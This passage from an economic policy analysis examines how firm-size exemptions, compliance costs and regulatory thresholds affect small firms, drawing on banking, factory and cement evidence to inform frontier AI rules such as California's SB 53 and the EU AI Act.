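With the earlier figures, a B of $1 million lowers the exemption threshold from $100 million to $80 million. With a B of $10 million, the threshold is negative, so no firm is small enough to qualify. Bradford's argument that some exemption is always efficient (before counting the exemption's own costs) fails here, because the benefit of regulating a firm no longer falls to zero as the firm's size does.

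The same formula can favour a large company. If its model can't do anything dangerous, B is close to zero and duties aimed at preventing catastrophe achieve almost nothing, whatever the company's revenue. A revenue threshold would still work reasonably well if only rich companies could build dangerous models, which is an empirical question. B is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on tiny probabilities. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk from a 1 in 100,000 reduction, yet the difference decides whether a small developer should be exempt.

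### When activity moves to exempt firms

Bradford's formula treats each firm's size as fixed, although Bradford discusses firms that merge or shrink. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models how firms change their size in response to the rule. In Kaplow's model, firms differ in productivity, and the government cannot observe these differences, whereas in Brock and Evans's model it can. Every unit of output causes harm, which the rule reduces but does not eliminate. The rule applies only to firms that produce more than a set quantity.

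Firms then divide into three groups. The most productive produce above the exemption threshold and comply, a middle group produces exactly at it to stay exempt, and the least productive would produce below it anyway. Many of the exempt firms would produce less if the rule covered them, and some would produce nothing. The exemption therefore increases the output that does the most harm per unit. Kaplow cites evidence from Becker and Henderson that American production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality.

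*Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, an Australian government research paper from the late 1990s, illustrates how lighter duties for small firms can reduce the overall benefit of regulation by shifting output to those firms. In one of its numerical examples, a uniform rule has a net benefit of $7.75 per unit of output at large firms and a net loss of $1.50 at small ones. Lighter duties turn the small firms' loss into a gain of 70 cents. But customers switch readily, and small firms' share of output rises from 30% to 40%. After deductions for lobbying and weaker competition, the average net benefit falls slightly, from $4.48 to $4.43 per unit. If the share had risen only to 35%, the average would have risen to $4.68.

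The Australian paper finds that lighter duties for small firms are more likely to help where small and large firms barely compete, or where a uniform rule would leave a few surviving firms able to overcharge. In either case, the lighter duties must preserve the rule's benefits. AI developers often compete for the same customers, so the case for lighter duties in AI rests mainly on the risk that the surviving firms would overcharge.

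Kaplow also shows that a firm's incentive to shrink below the exemption threshold can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a firm could make 100 units under the rule, each causing $1 of harm, or cut its output to 40 units and be exempt. Shrinking would reduce total harm from $100 to $80 if each exempt unit caused $2 of harm, but would raise it to $160 if each caused $4.

A firm on the verge of shrinking would earn the same profit after compliance costs whether or not it shrank, so its choice affects society only by changing the amount of harm. Firms ignore that change, so too few shrink when shrinking would reduce harm, and too many shrink when it would increase harm.

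This also explains why higher compliance costs need not justify a higher exemption threshold. A firm that shrinks to qualify saves its compliance costs but gives up profitable output. For a firm on the verge of shrinking, the savings equal the lost profit. Compliance costs still affect which firms are at that point, but Kaplow finds that this effect can favour either a higher or a lower threshold. If output outside the rule is harmful enough and output under it is nearly harmless, the best policy may be no exemption at all, however expensive the rule. Some small firms would then close, but their output would have done more harm than good.

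These results apply to AI only with some changes, because Kaplow assumes that harm is proportional to output. A developer that keeps its revenue at $490 million to stay below California's $500 million threshold can still offer a model with the same dangerous capabilities. It escapes the heavier duties without doing much to reduce the danger, so its incentive to stay small is probably too strong. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold has probably made a less dangerous one, which may improve safety. Kaplow also holds prices constant and sets competition policy aside, so his economic model cannot show how much extra harm would be worth accepting to keep an entrant in the market.

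Kaplow's ideal solution is to tax output by the harm it causes, at one rate for firms under the rule and a higher one for firms outside it. Firms could then choose whether to follow the rule. For catastrophic AI risks, however, nobody knows what the rates should be.

Governments could instead penalize firms after something goes wrong, but small firms may be unable to pay. In *Too Small to Regulate*, Basu and Dixit (2017) argue that limited liability makes it harder to impose severe enough penalties on many small firms than on a few large corporations. The government can also leave some of the monitoring to a large corporation's managers. Basu and Dixit weigh these advantages against the usual case for competition. Their argument about penalties is somewhat weaker when the harm is $100 billion, because a company worth $10 billion could pay only a tenth of it.

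### Whether small firms offend more

In *Should Size Matter When Regulating Firms?*, Anginer, Narayanan and colleagues (2012) warn against blanket exemptions because small firms may be more likely to offend. Official records are a poor guide to which firms offend more, because prosecutors may prefer large, visible targets and an exempt firm's harmful acts may never come to light. Anginer and colleagues therefore studied the backdating of executives' stock options, a kind of misconduct they could detect without relying on investigators.

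A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If a board grants options on 15 April, when the share price is $40, an executive can falsely report the date as 15 March, when the price was $30, and gain an extra $10 per share. Anginer and colleagues examined grants that American public companies reported from 2002 to 2005. They classified 490 companies as backdaters because more than 10% of each company's grant dates had one of the three lowest share prices in the surrounding 51 days.

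The companies suspected of backdating had an average market value of $213 million, compared with $284 million for all the companies. The 102 companies that federal authorities had investigated or prosecuted averaged $1.8 billion. Small companies were still over-represented among the suspects after adjustments for corporate governance, share performance and executive pay.

This is fairly weak evidence that small firms generally break rules more often. At least half the companies had three or fewer grant dates, so a single lucky date was enough to make a company a suspect. The suspects were also listed companies only a quarter smaller than average, and so very different from start-ups. Bradford's formula also depends on the amount of harm, and Anginer and colleagues did not measure how much the backdating caused at small and large companies.

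Their warning about official records is more convincing, and it applies to AI. A developer that is exempt from testing may have no alarming results to report, so a clean record would be little evidence that its model is safe. California partly addresses this by requiring frontier developers below the revenue threshold to report incidents too.

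## Surveys and accounts: what compliance costs large and small firms

The examples so far have assumed a figure for F, the fixed compliance cost. Economists have tried to measure compliance costs by surveying firms, reading their accounts and working out how much of their employees' time goes on regulation. One long-running survey covers American community banks (those with less than $10 billion in assets).

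### What small banks report

Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, analysed ten years of this survey, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, runs every spring. Each year from 2015 to 2024, between 370 and 606 banks, roughly a tenth of all American commercial banks, estimated how much of their spending in five categories went on compliance. Siems sorted the banks into four equal groups by assets and compared the smallest quarter with the largest. In 2024, each bank in the smallest quarter had less than $188 million in assets, and each in the largest had more than $922 million.

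| Spending category | Share spent on compliance, smallest quarter | Share spent on compliance, largest quarter | Years out of 10 with a significant gap (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 10 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 9 |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 10 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 1 |

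The ranges run from the lowest yearly average to the highest. Legal spending is the exception, with a clear gap only in 2017. The smallest banks' average rose from 20.5% in 2016 to 31.1% that year, then returned to 20.5% in 2018, which looks more like chance differences in which banks answered than a change in the law.

Siems and Ross conclude in *Too Small to Scale* that compliance behaves more like a fixed cost than a variable one. Their figures support this for consulting but not for payroll. In 2024, every bank in the largest group was at least about five times as large as any bank in the smallest group. If compliance work were entirely fixed, its share of payroll should have been under 3% in the largest group, compared with 13.9% in the smallest, but it was 9.6%.

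The formula F/R + v, with payroll in place of revenue, gives a rough split between fixed costs and costs that grow with the bank. Between 31% and 39% of the small banks' compliance payroll would be fixed. For consulting, where the share fell from 49.3% to 19.5%, the fixed part would be 60% to 76%. These estimates assume that spending grows in step with assets and that v is the same at every bank. If larger banks face extra rules, the true fixed part is bigger.

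Banks' accounts show modestly higher overhead at small banks than at large ones. Bongers, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, puts median overhead in 2025 at 2.68% of assets for banks with under $250 million in assets and 2.28% for those with over $10 billion. Overhead covers all costs except interest, including salaries and buildings. If compliance accounted for the whole gap of 0.4 percentage points, a bank with $200 million in assets would be at a disadvantage of $800,000 a year.

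The smallest quarter of banks in Siems's data earned average profits between 0.67% and 1.29% of assets a year, so a cost of 0.4% would be heavy but would not usually make a bank close. However, surveys leave out banks that have already closed. The number of American commercial banks fell from 5,338 to 3,914 over the decade, for many reasons besides regulation.

### How far to trust the answers

Bankers have a reason to give high figures, because CSBS presents the results to Congress and the remedy under discussion is lighter regulation for small banks. CSBS (2025) warns that banks choose whether to take part. Of the 268 that took part in 2025, 62 were in Texas.

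Compliance costs are hard to measure even when bankers report them honestly, because much of the work also serves the bank's own interests. A bank with no regulator would still audit its books and check whether borrowers could repay. Respondents in 2025 attributed 27% of their compliance costs to "safety and soundness" practices, the largest share of any type of rule, and a careful bank would follow some of those practices anyway. Siems and Ross acknowledge that one banker may record as compliance what another records as operations.

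If all banks exaggerated equally, the figures in the table would all be too high, but small banks would still report more than large ones. Exaggeration could create the gap only if small banks exaggerated more, which is possible because they have the most to gain. A gap that appears every year in four categories is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Economists can avoid this problem by inferring costs from what banks do to stay below a regulatory threshold.

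### Pollution control in factories

Spending on pollution control follows the opposite pattern. Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, used 321,526 yearly records from American factories between 1974 and 2005. They divided each plant's running costs for pollution control, including equipment depreciation, by the value of its output, and compared plants of different sizes, adjusting for industry, state and year.

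Many plants reported spending nothing, including 51% of those with fewer than 50 employees and 5% of those with 1,000 or more. Some of these zeros are probably genuine and others are gaps in reporting, so Becker and colleagues made two estimates. If every zero is genuine, the largest plants spent about $1.90 more per $1,000 of output than the smallest. If the zeros are gaps in reporting, the difference was $5.49. Adjusting for the plant's age and whether its owner had other plants reduced the estimates to $1.34 and $4.41.

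Becker and colleagues infer that small plants face lighter rules or less enforcement, and that this outweighs the fixed costs of compliance. The plants that reported spending still show signs of those fixed costs. In one of the two preferred versions of the first estimate, their cost per dollar of output fell with size, and in the other it fell and then rose. A small plant that does have to comply may therefore still be at a disadvantage.

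These results contradict a widely quoted claim by Crain and Crain (2010) that environmental rules cost small businesses almost five times as much per employee as large ones. Becker and colleagues cite Harrington, who called the evidence for economies of scale in this line of research "utterly without foundation". An earlier study in the series had measured firm size by number of employees and ignored sales, a measure that gave the opposite result. Crain and Crain's 2014 estimate shows a much smaller gap. *Employment and output effects of federal regulations on small business* (2023) reports their figures as $11,724 per employee for firms with fewer than 50 employees and $9,083 for firms with more than 100.

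The factory data cover plants that already exist. Becker and colleagues caution that regulators sometimes set stricter requirements for new plants, and that equipment costs may deter small plants from opening. An entrant could therefore face high costs even in an industry where small established firms pay little.

### A peak in the middle

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated compliance costs from job tasks and wages, without asking firms about compliance. They identified 829 regulatory tasks among 19,636 job task descriptions and estimated how much of each occupation's time those tasks take, which is about 34% for compliance officers. Using wage data for 2002 to 2014, they then calculated the share of each firm's wage bill that goes on compliance. For example, a firm with 100 equally paid employees, two of them compliance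 officers and the rest in jobs with no regulatory tasks, would spend about 0.7% of its wage bill on compliance.

The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under the narrowest definition of compliance and 3.33% under the broadest, which includes tax. The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms near that size spend a share about 47% higher than the smallest firms do and 18% higher than the largest do.

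Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions, which shield small firms from many requirements, and the fall to fixed costs, since large firms can concentrate compliance work among specialists. To separate these causes from enforcement, they used the fact that each federal agency matters more to some firms than to others, and that agencies changed their rules and inspections at different times. They found no sign that differences in enforcement shape the curve.

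Job titles would not reveal whether a small firm's manager does the compliance work personally. Trebbi and colleagues checked 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms, even for the same occupation.

Their measure also leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and any work firms buy from outside. They consider the second omission minor because industry surveys put outside advisers at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But Siems found that the gap between small and large banks was widest for consulting, so the measure may understate the burden on the smallest firms in particular.

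The bank survey still seems to conflict with this curve. Trebbi and colleagues also find a peak within finance, and most community banks probably have fewer than 500 employees, a range in which the share should rise with size. The most likely explanation is that finance includes many small firms with few regulatory duties, whereas even a tiny bank has to follow rules on money laundering, sound lending and consumer protection.

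Exemptions therefore seem to determine whether the burden falls steadily with firm size or peaks among mid-sized firms. A fixed compliance cost is heaviest, relative to size, for the smallest firms a rule covers, so exempting small firms puts the peak just above the exemption threshold. California's SB 53 would produce such a peak. If its heavier duties cost $10 million a year, they would take 2% of revenue from a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.1% from one with $10 billion. A developer just above the threshold may also be among the most likely to challenge an incumbent.

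### Paperwork for frontier AI

Frontier AI rules are too new to have a record like the banks', so the available figures are forecasts, and several cover only paperwork. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the US Commerce Department estimated about 333 hours a year per company. The department certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because it expected to cover only "well-resourced" technology companies.

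Official forecasts of this kind can be far too low or far too high. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Estimates of compliance costs also depend on the assumed wage. California's economists expected a privacy risk assessment to take a business 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire contractors, and at $148 an hour the same work would cost $17,760. The rule concerns ordinary businesses rather than frontier developers, but a small AI company without compliance staff would face the same problem.

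Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read the bill for New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These are guesses rather than measurements, and they concern an earlier, stricter version of the bill that required regular outside audits. Even the highest first-year estimate, at $148 an hour, comes to only about $416,000.

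An analysis for the California Legislature estimates that SB 53 will cost the state's Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year. The estimate does not cover developers' costs, which could be much higher or lower.

### Testing compared with training

The most detailed estimate of testing costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. It estimates the cost of complying with a draft article of the Act that the European Parliament had proposed for developers of general-purpose models. It assumes a developer would add five staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and keep them longer for larger models. It also includes outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The table converts its percentages and staffing assumptions into euros.

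| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Total as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.36m | €0.10m | €0.36m | €0.82m | €61m | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €0.48m | €0.14m | €0.36m | €0.98m | €234m | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €0.64m | €0.41m | €0.36m | €1.41m | €1,993m | 0.07% |

Investment rises about 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, while compliance costs do not double. These costs are almost fixed, but they are also tiny compared with the cost of building the model. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP (METR, 2026). By this estimate, such a developer would spend less than a thousandth of its investment on compliance.

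The estimate may also be biased, since The Future Society recommended stricter requirements and so had a reason to find low costs, just as bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to report high ones. It did make some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation that the developer has to repeat. But it calls the calculations "back-of-the-envelope", and it made them before the Act's final text and the code of practice were available. Its documentation and quality figure comes largely from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which priced those tasks for high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

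The price of outside evaluation is especially uncertain. When The Future Society made its estimates, universities and nonprofits did most of this work, so their fees did not reflect what commercial evaluators would charge. The Future Society based its figures on conversations with experts and on other regulated industries.

A small developer would probably pay more than the table implies, because The Future Society assumes that the company already has a testing team and would add five staff. Leading developers had such teams in 2023, but an entrant without one would have to build it. A rule that requires what incumbents already do voluntarily therefore costs them least.

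The investment figures may also be too high for a newcomer. They include the cost of buying all the chips, but a company that rents computing power for a few months pays much less. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties, in the tens of millions of euros. If training cost €30 million, compliance costs of €0.98 million would add about 3%, not 0.42%.

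Suppose that testing and paperwork cost a developer $1 million per model. That is 0.2% of a $500 million training budget, which would hardly affect an investor's decision, but about 17% of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the base model from which it built R1. This cost is unlikely to drive out a company near the frontier, but if the rules covered small laboratories and university groups that train models cheaply, it could discourage them.

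### Security and delay

None of these estimates of AI compliance costs includes the full cost of protecting a model's weights from theft. The Future Society's total covers only evaluation, documentation and quality management, although the draft article it examined also required cybersecurity. Rinehart's estimates, which he got from chatbots, cover hours of work but not equipment.

There is no good figure for the cost of security, only a likely pattern. Much of the cost depends on how capable the thieves are, and a spy agency would want a dangerous model whether its developer had 50 employees or 5,000. Encryption, secure facilities and background checks would therefore take up a larger share of a small company's budget. But part of the cost grows with size, because a company that runs its models in more data centres has more to protect.

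The estimates also leave out delay, which can cost a company far more than the tests themselves. Under the EU code, most tests should take at least 20 business days, or four weeks. Suppose an entrant spends $10 million a month on staff and computing and has nothing to sell until it releases its first model. If testing delays the release by four weeks, the entrant spends about $9 million more before it earns anything, which is nine times the $1 million assumed for testing and paperwork.

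An incumbent in the same position can keep selling its previous model. It may lose more money than the entrant, since a better model would have earned more, but it does not risk running out of cash. The delay is shorter for both companies if testers can start before training ends or work while engineers prepare the release. An entrant that has to wait for one of a few qualified evaluators could lose much more than four weeks.

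## Size thresholds: how banks behave just below the line

When a bank turns away profitable business to stay below a regulatory threshold, its behaviour is better evidence of the rule's cost than a survey answer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, set several such thresholds, and lawmakers later moved some of them.

### What each threshold triggers

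The first major threshold is $10 billion in assets. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post by Morgan and Yang on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes what changes there. A bank gains a new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose examiners' manual is 924 pages long. When a customer pays by debit card, the bank can charge the shop no more than 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, about half the previous average fee. At the time, the bank also had to run yearly stress tests, which forecast its losses and capital in a bad economy.

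The Act's next threshold, for stricter standards, was $50 billion. A 2018 law raised it to $100 billion (Banes, De Ghenghi and colleagues, 2019, *Visual Memorandum*). In 2019, regulators divided large banks into four categories, mainly by size.

| Assets above | Rules | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Dodd-Frank | Consumer bureau examinations, cap on debit-card fees, the bank's own stress tests (for most banks, until 2018) |
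| $50 billion | Dodd-Frank, until 2018 | Extra capital and liquidity requirements, Federal Reserve stress tests, a yearly plan for winding the bank up |
| $100 billion | 2019 rules | Federal Reserve stress tests every two years, liquidity requirements |
| $250 billion | 2019 rules | Yearly Federal Reserve stress tests, the bank's own tests every two years, tighter leverage and liquidity requirements |
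| $700 billion | 2019 rules | The bank's own tests every year, stricter liquidity requirements |

The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls size thresholds objective and transparent, but warns that a single cut-off can create "cliff" effects. A bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion takes on every duty in the first row at once.

### How bunching reveals cost

Bunching is an excess of firms just below a regulatory threshold. A bank will stay there only if crossing would cost it more than the growth it gives up is worth, so the most growth any bank gives up to stay below shows how much crossing costs.

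Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) built a model to measure this in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*. They treat regulation as a tax that takes a fraction τ of a bank's yearly profit once the bank crosses the threshold. Profit is the bank's assets multiplied by its margin, the gap between the interest rate it earns and the rate it pays. A bank has to pay higher interest to attract more money, so its margin shrinks as it grows, and its profit peaks at a certain size.

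Suppose a bank's best size is x times the threshold. If it stays at the threshold, it has only 1/x of the assets, but in the model its margin is 1 + ln x times as high. It therefore keeps (1 + ln x)/x of its profit. The bank is indifferent between staying and crossing when the tax equals the profit it would lose by staying:

τ = 1 − (1 + ln x)/x

For example, a bank that would be most profitable at $12 billion in assets gives up a sixth of them by staying at $10 billion. Its margin rises by 18%, so its profit falls by only 1.5%. A bank with a best size of $10.5 billion would lose 0.12% of its profit. If crossing the threshold costs 0.41% of profit, the first bank crosses and the second stays at $10 billion. Crossing and staying are equally profitable for a bank with a best size of $10.97 billion.

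The last assets a bank adds before reaching its best size earn it very little, so a cost of 0.41% can lead it to give up almost 9% of its assets. Obvious bunching just below a threshold therefore doesn't prove that a rule is expensive.

To estimate τ, Alvero and colleagues used quarterly data on American banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Before the Act, there were 109 records of banks with $10–11 billion for every 100 with $9–10 billion. After the Act, there were 42. They assumed that, without regulation, bank sizes would follow a power law, in which the number of banks falls smoothly as size rises. They then found the τ that best reproduced the excess below each threshold, allowing for banks' imperfect control of their size.

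| Threshold and period | Largest bank that would hold back | Cost of crossing, as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, 2010–2018 | $10.97 billion | 0.41% |
| $50 billion, 2010–2018 | $52.4 billion | 0.11% |
| $10 billion, after the 2018 law | $10.70 billion | 0.22% |
| $50 billion, after the 2018 law | $50.1 billion | 0.003% |
| $10 billion, before Dodd-Frank | $10.00 billion | 0.005% |
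| $20 billion, where no rule applied | $20.02 billion | 0.004% |

The checks in the last two rows suggest that banks were avoiding the rules rather than settling on round numbers. The drop after 2018 also supports this, although it rests on only six quarters of data. Some bunching remained at $10 billion, possibly because the fee cap still applied there.

A bank with $50 billion in assets earned about $800 million a year and faced the costs of both the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. Together, these costs took 0.52% of its profit, or $4.16 million, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. *Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki, 2026) attributes the whole sum to the $50 billion threshold, but about $3.3 million of it comes from the rules that start at $10 billion.

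### How the estimates compare with banks' own figures

Alvero and colleagues found four published figures for the cost of Dodd-Frank, ranging from 0.9% to 9.9% of banks' profits. The lowest came from JPMorgan and Citigroup, and the highest from a magazine's survey of ten banks. All four are above the 0.41–0.52% estimated from bunching, as we would expect if banks exaggerate. They may also have done so in the community bank survey.

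The comparison is a little unfair to the banks, though, because bunching reflects only the costs that begin at a threshold, while survey respondents may count the costs of every part of the Act. Two of the four figures were also outside estimates, not the banks' own reports.

Estimates based on bunching may also understate what the rules cost banks. According to the New York Fed post, Federal Reserve economists estimated that the debit-card cap alone cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets a combined $10 billion or so a year. The averages in Alvero and colleagues' data imply that those banks earned very roughly $200 billion a year, so the cap would have taken about 5% of their profits, 12 times the bunching estimate for all the rules at that threshold.

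Banks near $10 billion may have done less debit-card business than the largest banks. But staying below the threshold may also cost a bank more than the model assumes, for example if the customers it turns away never return. A bank might then cross the threshold even though the rules were expensive, and the model would underestimate the cost of the rules.

Alvero and colleagues compared the accounts of banks above and below $10 billion in assets and found no significant increase in legal, auditing or staff costs after the Dodd-Frank Act. They don't conclude that the rules cost banks nothing. A capital requirement can reduce profit without appearing as an expense, and banks that would have found the rules costly could stay below the threshold.

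They also simulated the whole market and found that the Act reduces the average profit of banks above $50 billion by 1.3%. Yet those banks' share of all assets rises by 0.02%, as medium-sized banks limit their growth and fewer new banks enter. The effect is tiny, but it shows that strict rules for the largest firms can increase their market share even while reducing their profits.

### Slower growth below $10 billion

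Morgan and Yang followed banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets to see which ones crossed the threshold and stayed above it for the next four quarters. Banks did so in 25 of 167 cases before the Act (15%) and 16 of 217 afterwards (7%). Each case is one bank in one quarter, so a bank that stayed at $9.5 billion for two years counts eight times, and the 217 cases involve far fewer separate banks.

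A weak economy could also have slowed growth after 2010, but Morgan and Yang found no similar change in the distribution of banks between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, likewise found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. These banks also charged higher interest on commercial loans, so their borrowers paid part of the cost of staying below the thresholds.

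Slower growth can be desirable in banking, because the failure of a very large bank can damage the whole economy. The New York Fed post quotes Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on size. But few people consider a $10 billion bank a threat to the economy, so there is little reason to welcome the lost competition at that threshold on these grounds.

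### Several small steps instead of one large one

The 2019 rules introduced smaller steps, which made it possible to test whether these hold banks back less. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) used data from 2016 to 2023 in their Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*. After the $50 billion threshold was removed, bunching below it decreased and banks grew past it about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion.

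Siedlarek and Wang suggest that the $100 billion threshold has a stronger effect because it introduces new kinds of duties, while the $250 billion threshold mostly tightens existing ones. Neither threshold stopped banks from growing. Five banks crossed $100 billion under the new rules, compared with four before, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two. Those numbers are too small to show much, and pandemic-era deposits and inflation were making banks larger anyway.

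Alvero and colleagues' formula suggests that replacing one large threshold with several smaller ones would lead more banks to limit their growth. If crossing a single threshold costs 0.4% of profit, banks whose most profitable size would otherwise be up to about 10% above it stay below it. If regulators split that cost equally among four thresholds, each would have this effect on banks up to about 5% above it. With equally many banks near each threshold, twice as many in total would limit their growth, though each would give up only about half as much.

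### Raising the thresholds

American regulators now want to raise many of these thresholds. According to Banking Dive, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested in January 2026 linking them to nominal gross domestic product (GDP), which rises with both inflation and economic growth. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that five banks would drop out of the category that starts at $250 billion. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion.

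In June 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed raising the threshold for its resolution plans from $50 billion to $100 billion and then indexing it to inflation, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The FDIC also proposed treating banks with up to $30 billion in assets, instead of $10 billion, as small when it calculates their insurance fees. Seay (2026) reports that this would reclassify 76 banks.

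In October the Federal Reserve announced plans to raise the size thresholds for tougher standards, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. At the start of December it was still considering a mechanism to update its thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Indexing prevents a threshold from gradually covering more banks just because prices have risen. Banks still have an incentive to bunch just below the threshold, wherever it moves. A one-off increase of 42% also goes beyond maintenance if the original threshold was too high, as some people concluded from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

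### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, roughly tripled its assets between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, to more than $200 billion. Dodd-Frank originally set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but the 2019 rules raised the first threshold to $100 billion. SVB invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023, before SVB had taken its first Federal Reserve stress test, depositors withdrew their money so fast that the bank collapsed.

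The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB) failure, led by Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, attributed it to poor management, weakened rules and lax oversight by Fed staff (Fortune, 2023). Barr wrote that supervisors had not acted with "sufficient force and urgency", and that the failure had spread through the financial system in ways the 2019 rules had not anticipated. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* adds that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

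Bowman disputes the emphasis on weakened rules and commissioned an outside review from Starling Trust Sciences, a consulting firm. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that the initial findings, released in September 2026, attribute SVB's failure to a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and unclear responsibility for decisions, not to deregulation. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) notes that the review has so far mainly reassessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews.

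Both sides have a stake in the dispute. A February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) says that Bowman voted for the deregulation that earlier reviews had called a key contributor. A June letter on the committee's website alleges that the consulting firm has a significant conflict of interest. Barr was reviewing the institution he helped to run.

The 31 open findings support Bowman's view that supervisors already knew enough to act. The rules are still relevant, because a capital or liquidity requirement applies automatically, whereas a supervisor has to decide to enforce a finding. Firm rules therefore matter most when supervisors hesitate. We can't tell from one failure whether stricter rules would have saved the bank.

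### What carries over to AI

In Alvero and colleagues' data, the average bank grew by 7.7% a year. At that rate, a bank with $9 billion in assets needs about 17 months to reach $10 billion, and it can sell securities if it gets too close. A single training run lasting months can take an AI developer from far below a training-compute threshold to far above it. The developer can plan around the threshold before the run but, unlike a bank, cannot shrink back below it afterwards.

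Developers are therefore most likely to bunch below a compute threshold if they would otherwise have only just crossed it. A developer planning to exceed the threshold by 10% could trim its training run and lose very little capability, so it might do this to avoid even a modest compliance cost. The smaller model would be nearly as dangerous as the planned one. A developer planning to use five times the threshold would have to give up four-fifths of its compute, and would probably accept the rules instead.

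SVB's missing stress test shows the risk of delaying duties after a company crosses a threshold. If an AI developer's duties began a year after it crossed one, its model could be in wide use before anyone had to test it. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by covering developers once they begin a large enough training run. But its heavier duties also depend on revenue, most of which arrives after release, so they might not apply to a new company's first powerful model during its first months on the market.

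The banks' argument for indexing thresholds applies poorly to AI models. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor quoted in the ABA Banking Journal, argues that a bank's importance depends on its size relative to the economy. A model's ability to help someone make a weapon does not shrink when the economy grows or other developers train larger models. Indexing a revenue threshold to inflation would be reasonable, but raising a compute threshold should require evidence that models below the new level are safe or that defences have improved.

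Regulators will also find it much harder to measure bunching in AI. Siedlarek and Wang could not analyse the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it between 2020 and 2023. With five to ten frontier developers in the United States, a gap just above a threshold could easily be due to chance. Developers' internal plans for training runs would be better evidence, especially plans they cut back after a law passed.

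## Before-and-after studies: entry and concentration in cement, medicines and devices

Economists test whether a rule keeps new firms from opening by comparing entry before and after the rule changes, ideally alongside a similar industry or country where it did not change. Bunching cannot show this because it only measures how existing firms respond to a rule.

### Cement plants after 1990

Cement is cheap and heavy. American producers paid about $6 a ton to ship it up to 50 miles and $26 to ship it 500 miles or more, when the average price was about $67 a ton. Plants therefore compete mainly with other plants nearby. The median regional market has only four firms, so the absence of one rival matters a great deal.

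*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) examines how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected cement markets. The amendments required existing plants to get operating permits, which the industry estimated would cost $5–10 million. A company building a new plant also had to pay engineers to study its effects on local air and water, which added roughly another $5–10 million. The Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to issue final limits for the newly covered pollutants. In the meantime, the amendments raised the cost of opening a plant but hardly changed the cost of making a ton of cement.

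Ryan's data cover American plants from 1980 to 1998. New plants opened 15 times before 1990 and four times afterwards, while closures fell from 51 to 6. These counts don't show what entry cost, so Ryan inferred it in three steps:

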